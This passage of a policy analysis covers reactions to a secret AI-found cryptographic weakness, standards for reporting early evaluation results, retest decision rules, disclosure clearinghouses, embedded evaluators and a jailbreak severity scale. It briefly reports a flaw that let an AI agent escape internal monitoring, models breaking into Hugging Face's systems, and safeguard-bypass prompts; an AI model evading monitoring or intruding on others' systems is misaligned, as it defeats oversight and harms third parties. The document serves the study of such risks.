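| Sunday | $47,000 | −21% |
| Monday, just after midnight | $47,700 | −20% |

Thursday's fall was therefore less than half of the total. Between Thursday's partial recovery and Saturday's low, bitcoin lost another 24%. No official had announced a new finding in that time, but traders had heard about the NSA's request for a pause and Shkreli's rumour. Forced selling also made the fall worse. A trader who puts in $20,000 and borrows $80,000 to buy bitcoin loses the whole $20,000 if the price falls 20%, so the exchange sells the trader's coins before then, which lowers the price further. CoinDesk reported more than $4.48 billion of these forced closures in 24 hours across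 all cryptocurrencies, $3.66 billion of it from traders who had bet on rising prices.

The effect of news on the price was clearest on Saturday, when Bitcoin rose 3% within three minutes of the companies' statement, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700. Other news is unlikely to have caused such a fast rise. By mid-afternoon the price was back near $43,200, so the reassurance hadn't lasted. The larger rebound on Sunday also followed the statement, but many other things can move the price over a day or more.

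Assuming that breaking the signatures would make bitcoin worthless, the 14% fall would be fair if the news raised the chance of a break by 14 percentage points. Saturday's low would require a rise of 31 points, or more if bitcoin would keep some of its value. Geoffrey Kendrick of Standard Chartered estimated that about 2 million bitcoins, roughly a tenth of the total, sit in wallets whose public keys are already visible, which makes them the easiest targets. Owners can move their coins to safer addresses, a sensible precaution that takes very little effort. On Thursday, four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to such addresses.

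Bitcoin is still harder to protect than a bank, which can order its staff to change methods. Bitcoin's users have to agree on a change across the whole network, and they have no timetable. Thursday's fall could therefore have been a reasonable response to a vague but official warning. Saturday's low is more likely to have been an overreaction, because forced sales and a false rumour contributed to it. But if the secret attack works on bitcoin's curve and is close to practical, even $41,000 was too high.

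Before the market opened on Thursday, CrowdStrike shares were up 8.5%, Palo Alto Networks 10% and Cloudflare 11%. Investors expected companies to buy more protection, whereas in March they had sold security shares on the same kind of news. They may have been right this time, since someone has to carry out all the replacements, but these three companies won't necessarily get most of the work.

### An urgent warning or a confused rollout?

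In the government's favour, organisations can adopt ML-KEM without knowing the details of the attack, as they could with Kaminsky's patch, so withholding the attack did defenders little harm. Publishing it might have let criminals and foreign governments use it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

The companies' plans suggest that the concern was real. Both said they were moving their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, with critical systems finishing earlier. Moving early takes money and engineers away from other work, so it is better evidence than a warning alone. Other organizations may not need to move as quickly, because AI companies have unusually valuable secrets and know that foreign spies want them.

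Acting early is also fairly inexpensive for organisations that must switch by about 2030 anyway, because only the extra cost of hurrying counts. Suppose bringing the work forward costs an additional $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if a practical attack arrived in the meantime. The rule *p* > *C*/*H* then favours hurrying if the chance of such an attack is above 2%. The secret findings could easily justify an estimate that high. But *C* rises quickly if people panic. Soghoian fears a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that hasty changes can take down important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

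The case against the rollout is that it caused avoidable confusion. The NSA signed two statements on the same day that seemed to disagree. It issued them two days after the lattice papers, without saying that the papers were unrelated. Some readers naturally concluded that the new standards were in trouble, which gave them a reason to delay the switch that the government wanted. Britain's agency corrected this on Thursday, but the companies didn't until Saturday. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, said nothing until late on Thursday, and its statement discussed the published research without mentioning the private findings. Soghoian also writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so they couldn't correct mistakes in public.

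Haste may explain some of this. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. But the agency had kept the matter secret since the summer, and without helping an attacker it could have prepared a page explaining whom the warning concerned, whether RSA was an acceptable substitute and why the lattice papers were a separate matter.

Deciding whether to name the weak method is harder. An attacker who knows that a particular curve is weak knows where to look, and may have an AI model to help. But even Kaminsky named the system that people had to patch, and the NSA's list led Valsorda to a detailed guess almost immediately. Schneier's note made that guess more widely known. Withholding the name protected very little if the guess is right, and if it's wrong, people are hurrying to replace the wrong thing first.

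On the public evidence, officials were right to call for an earlier switch, since even a small chance of a practical attack would justify one, and it was reasonable to keep the method secret. But they delivered the warning badly. Their contradictory tone, their silence about the lattice papers and their failure to give a clear answer about RSA added alarm without helping to protect the secret.

### Should the research stop?

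The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she reasons that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If defenders stop looking, an adversary may find the weakness first and say nothing. Cryptography also gains trust only by surviving attempts to break it, which HAWK did not.

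The strength of this argument depends on whether others could soon make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third group could too. But both have some of the strongest models in the world, so this is only weak evidence that a less advanced laboratory could do the same. A pause gives defenders time if rivals are years behind, but if rivals are only months behind, its main effect is to keep defenders from learning about the weaknesses.

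A pause would also keep researchers from turning a partial weakness into a working attack worth stealing, an advantage that Goldwasser's argument doesn't remove. Companies have leaked secrets before. A compromise would be to let a small, well-guarded team continue, as the NSA reportedly proposed. But the NSA also breaks codes, and if it sees every finding first, it might prefer to exploit some of the flaws before anyone fixes them. Soghoian argues that the existing government process for deciding when to reveal flaws already favours secrecy, and would rather have NIST speak for the government.

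The two companies quoted Goldwasser in support of their testing. Her argument fits the testing well but gives less support to keeping the results secret indefinitely, because outside cryptographers can't test, improve or correct a finding they haven't seen.

### What outsiders can't yet judge

For everyone outside the small briefed group, the December findings are an extreme case of preliminary results. The British agency's word "valid" is somewhat reassuring, since the agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it had heard about the discovery from the NSA and hasn't said whether its own mathematicians checked the work. The public doesn't know which methods are affected, how many bits of strength they have lost, how much an attack would cost or whether it requires a quantum computer.

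Most judgements about the reaction depend on these missing facts. If 256-bit curves still have 110 bits of strength, the warning was a prudent reminder and bitcoin's fall was far too large. If they have only 75 bits, a wealthy government might already be able to forge signatures, and Horne's "measured approach" would look like false reassurance. Publication would also help settle whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies reported them, though probably only if the agency released its own records.

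The companies could have made later checking easier by publishing a cryptographic commitment to their findings, as Anthropic did for the flaws found through Project Glasswing. The companies' statement mentions neither a commitment nor a publication date, and no obvious event would trigger publication. Project Zero can publish 30 days after a company fixes its software, but some devices will go on using the old curves for decades.

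## Rules for reporting early findings and deciding when to act

The US government had a reason to withhold details of the December cryptography findings. Most early test results are far less sensitive, but the people who publish them often omit ordinary facts readers need, such as which version of a model they tested. Adding those facts takes little effort, but agreeing beforehand on how to respond to a result is harder because companies and governments then lose some freedom to decide case by case.

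### What an early result must state

A reader needs seven facts to use an early result. The table gives them for AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, with a suggested entry in the last row.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | An earlier checkpoint than the one Anthropic's partners received |
| Number of attempts | 10, of which 3 succeeded |
| 95% interval | 7% to 65% |
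| Elicitation | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Baseline | Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0 of 10 |
| What was not tested | Networks with defenders or security software |
| What would change the conclusion | No successes in 20 attempts on a similar network |

A tester who can't fill in the last row probably hasn't reached a clear conclusion. If the warning is urgent, the other rows can say "unknown", since a reader who knows there was no baseline is better off than one who assumes there was. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also asks testers to explain why they ran the test and which uses of the model it concerns.

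The most detailed published standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a 28-item checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers six of the seven facts but has no separate item for what the testers left out. Other items cover how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. If a detail is too dangerous to print, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. The scores reflect only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks.

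Company reports from early 2025, before this standard existed, fell well short of it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three of the most detailed reports available. On its best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. None of the three included full details of elicitation or a concrete description of what evidence would overturn its conclusions. The grading involved some judgement, and all three graders had helped to write STREAM, but they invited the companies to object before settling the grades.

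One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as the older o1. It had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. When the test's designers required models to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and the designers published their recommended method only later, but few readers could have guessed that the easier version might hide an improvement.

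Companies' policies promise much less than STREAM asks for. Twenty companies had agreed to publish safety policies by December 2025 and twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and the reasoning behind each release. Anthropic promised "key information" without sensitive details. Neither passage mentions intervals or numbers of attempts, so a company could keep its promise and still publish a score that readers can't interpret. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests three levels of reporting in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) to balance openness against the risk of helping attackers.

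### Fixing the response in advance

Companies set the capability thresholds in their safety policies before testing begins, as Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss a bad score on a profitable model, or for a frightened official to treat an ordinary score as significant.

A usable rule sets the response as well as the threshold. It names the step, who takes it, how quickly, and what would end it. For example, a developer might promise that if its model can exploit flaws that no public model can, it will restrict hacking requests within 24 hours, tell a named agency and finish a second test within two weeks. The restriction would lapse after 30 days unless the developer gave written reasons for keeping it.

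Fixed thresholds go out of date, because a skill that is alarming this year may be freely available next year. Comparing a model with whatever is publicly available on the day of the test avoids this problem. Companies can also rewrite their rules, as Anthropic did days before it released Claude Opus 4. A notice period for changes would help, though an emergency may still require an unplanned step. In that case, whoever departs from the rule should publish the reasons.

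### A second test

In the worked example, a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous has about a 30% chance after one positive test. Suppose testers now give the 135 flagged models a second, independent test with the same error rates. It flags 32 of the 40 dangerous models and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. The chance that a model with two flags is dangerous is

32 / (32 + 9.5) ≈ 77%

The drawback is that a dangerous model now goes undetected if either test misses it. The first test misses 20% of dangerous models, while a rule that requires two positives misses 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The table compares three rules for 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous.

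| Rule for acting | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test, positive | 10 | 95 |
| Two tests, both positive | 18 | about 10 |
| Two tests, either positive | 2 | about 180 |

The evidence required can reasonably depend on how disruptive a step is. One positive result can be enough to add a filter that causes little disruption, while a more disruptive step, such as a withdrawal, should usually require two.

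A model with one positive and one negative result has about an 8.6% chance of being dangerous, which is still above the original 5%. The results don't cancel out because the test is right more often about safe models than about dangerous ones, so in this case a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one.

The 77% also depends on the two tests making errors independently. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from a flaw that the second test shares, such as the same leaked questions. The second test would then wrongly flag 55% of the 95 safe models that the first test flagged, or about 52, and a second positive would raise the chance of danger only from 30% to 38%. Having a different team run the same questions is therefore much less useful than running a test of a different design.

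### Acting while the retest is under way

A second test is worth waiting for only if it could change the response. With the costs in the worked example, it couldn't, because the filter was the best step whenever the chance of danger was between about 7% and 83%, and the second test would leave that chance at either 8.6% or 77%.

The answer changes if the drawbacks are different. Suppose a danger, if real, does 10 units of harm a week. A crude filter prevents half of the harm and has drawbacks worth 1 unit a week, while a withdrawal prevents all of it and has drawbacks worth 4. The filter is the best step when the probability that the danger is real is between 20% and 60%. Below that range, it is better to do nothing, and above it, it is better to withdraw the model. A second test takes two weeks, and the decision that follows lasts for ten more. The table shows the expected gain over the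 12 weeks for a model with one flag.

| Plan | Gain compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Withdraw for 12 weeks | −12.4 |
| Filter for 12 weeks | +5.8 |
| Withdraw during the retest, then decide | +9.3 |
| Do nothing during the retest, then decide | +11.4 |
| Filter during the retest, then decide | +12.4 |

The temporary filter is the best plan, although most of the gain comes from the second test. That test is negative about 69% of the time, and the developer can then remove the filter. Otherwise, the developer withdraws the model with much better evidence than it had at first.

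Higher stakes can reverse this. If the danger would do 30 units of harm a week and the drawbacks stayed the same, withdrawal would be the best step whenever the probability that the danger is real was above 20%, so the developer should withdraw the model before testing it again. That is the best general argument for a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, but it holds only if the withdrawal prevents the harm.

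Some retests, such as laboratory trials in biology, take so long that people may forget the filter was meant to be temporary. With an expiry date, someone has to decide again whether to keep it, even if the new evidence is late.

### A clearinghouse for warnings

Someone who finds a dangerous capability also has to know whom to tell. The 2024 proposal by O’Brien and colleagues for Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities would put a government clearinghouse at the centre. ("Dual-use" here means useful for both harm and defence.) Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, give a shorter version with a budget. A report would go through four steps:

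1. A company, government tester or independent researcher reports the capability. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report, and others could choose to.
2. The clearinghouse sorts the reports by urgency.
3. It sends each important report to a working group for that kind of risk, led by an agency with the right expertise. The Energy Department might lead on nuclear weapons, for instance.
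4. The group checks the threat and prepares a response, if possible before the public hears. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council.

The third and fourth steps are the most useful for preventing overreaction, because specialists would see a report before anyone acted on it. The clearinghouse would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, one employee could spend about three and a half working days on each, enough to sort them but not to repeat many tests. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much if they fear being punished for leaving something out, or too little if they fear their reports won't have legal protection.

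The choice of agency is a weakness. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted the clearinghouse in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already received such reports and had technical staff. But the bureau also runs export controls, which the government used against Fable 5. Companies may be reluctant to send early findings to an office that can shut down their products. The memo mentions the government's AI safety institute as an alternative, noting that it belongs to an agency that isn't a regulator.

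President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a narrower system. It established what Anthropic calls an "interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse", which the company promised to join. The name suggests it handles software flaws, so there might still be nowhere to report a worrying biology result. According to Lawfare, the order also called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Thirty days is enough time to run a second test of hacking skills but not a trial of laboratory work.

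The new system doesn't seem to have shaped the response to Fable 5. Nine days after the order, Amazon's finding reached senior officials by phone. Two weeks after the withdrawal, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the severity of the bypass as contested.

The administration has kept its criteria for reviewing models secret, which defeats much of the purpose of deciding in advance. A developer can't prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials changed it after seeing a result. Some test details have to stay secret because a developer could train its model to pass. But the government could publish the general steps, such as "a narrow bypass leads to a fix within a week", and keep the test questions private. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full criteria and reveal the criteria after a decision, which would at least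 prove that they hadn't changed.

Independent researchers often have fewer options. Most AI companies exclude safeguard bypasses from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is more open. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. However, the programme covers only hacking, and Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

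### Evaluators inside the companies

Some findings depend on access that only a company can give. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. One flaw let an agent avoid monitoring if someone changed a single setting. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both visits and sets out four ways to publish the results.

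| What evaluators publish | What the public can judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| A statement that the review took place | Who ran it, why and when |
| A summary | The main findings and limits, but little of the evidence |
| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and reasoning |

The second option can be falsely reassuring, because people may assume that a company that allowed a review also passed it.

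Some agreements might also include an exit clause, which lets the company block the findings. Suppose evaluators find serious problems in four of ten reviews, and the companies block two of those four reports. The public sees eight reports, two of which describe serious problems, so the rate appears to be 25% when it is 40%. An exit clause that requires the company to disclose each review's purpose and dates limits this distortion, because readers would know that two reports were missing. But companies might not agree to reviews at all without some power to block publication.

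OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face incident except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms, though the evaluators explained how much the redactions mattered. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower right to redact, under which a company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad. Evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions and would publish detailed reports at least every three months.

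Three months is too long to hold back an urgent finding, so Charnock and colleagues also propose a way to report it privately. Evaluators would first tell a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board if the problem remained unsolved, and in the most serious cases a government body. Companies may resist the last step while reviews are voluntary.

Evaluators have their own conflicts of interest. They may hope for another contract or a job at the company they are reviewing. Disclosure rules, a waiting period before taking such a job, and a ban on payments that depend on the findings would help. Excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company would be impractical because too few people have the necessary skills.

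### What the law requires

European and Californian law requires some reporting, but mainly about new models and actual incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for the first incident report, depending on the harm. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks around the time of release, but the code guarantees the public at most a summary. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also requires qualified outside evaluators. METR (2025) has written a sample safety framework, based mainly on the code, that any company can copy.

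California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new advanced model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Developers can redact published documents but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

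A striking test score isn't by itself an incident under either law. If the model is unreleased, regulators might not hear about the score for weeks or months, and the public might not hear at all. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, which can show whether a company follows its own rules but comes too late to help with an early warning.

### Scoring a safeguard bypass

One dispute in June 2026 was over how serious Amazon's bypass was, and there was no agreed scale for judging it. A bypass alone is a poor reason to act, because recalling every model that has one would mean recalling every model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of safeguards can stop every attempt to get round them.

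Anthropic outlined its proposed scale on June 30 and published a fuller version in early July. Anthropic still calls this version an early draft. It scores a bypass on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models?
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort does it take to turn the method into a real attack?
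- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find or obtain the method?

The sum gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0.

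In a hypothetical case, a trusted tester finds a way, after months of specialist work, to make a public model write expert-level attacks on two types of software flaw. No other available model can do this. The method takes a skilled user about 30 tries, and the tester reports it only to the developer. The table shows the report's scores on the day it arrives and after two possible changes.

| | Day of the report | Someone posts a version that works first time | A free model can do the same |
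|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Maximum | Not scored |

The public post makes the bypass much more urgent, even though the model is no more capable than before. The free model lowers the same bypass's score to CJS-0. An official who receives a score therefore needs to know its date and which other models the scorer tried.

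*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples of CJS ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and help with a standard attack from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Because the scores are added, a well-known trick that helps attackers slightly with many tasks could get a higher total than a secret method that helps them a great deal with one. Reviewers could raise the secret method's level, but they couldn't lower the trick's.

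The scale also favours Anthropic in the case that led to its creation. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. If so, the capability gain was zero, and the bypass that led to the withdrawal rates CJS-0. That rating may well be right, but because Anthropic both designed the scale and ran the comparison, a tester with no stake in the result should do the scoring.

Resilient Cyber raises a similar objection, comparing the arrangement to software makers grading their own flaws, and recommends that an independent standards group run the scale. Its author isn't neutral either, having helped found a rival scoring project at one of the groups the article recommends. But its warning from ordinary software security is useful. For years US agencies used a flaw's severity score to decide how quickly to fix it, and research found that choosing flaws by severity alone was no better than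 choosing them at random. A bypass in a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same bypass in a model that controls a company's servers, but Anthropic's four questions don't cover where people use the model.

### Would the rules reduce overreaction?

Nobody has shown that any of these rules reduces overreaction. The reporting standards in medicine and psychology that STREAM's supporters cite mainly help specialists judge research, and an official with an hour to decide may not read a checklist. The rules could even make things worse, because a full set of numbers can make a poor test look authoritative, and requiring two positive tests can delay the response to a real danger.

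An inexpensive experiment could test part of this. Researchers could give each official an invented evaluation result and ask them to choose between doing nothing, adding a filter and withdrawing the model. Half would see only a headline and a score, while the rest would also see the seven facts. With about 170 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share who overreacted from 50% to 35%. Some of the invented results should justify a withdrawal, because otherwise officials who ignored every warning would appear to perform well.
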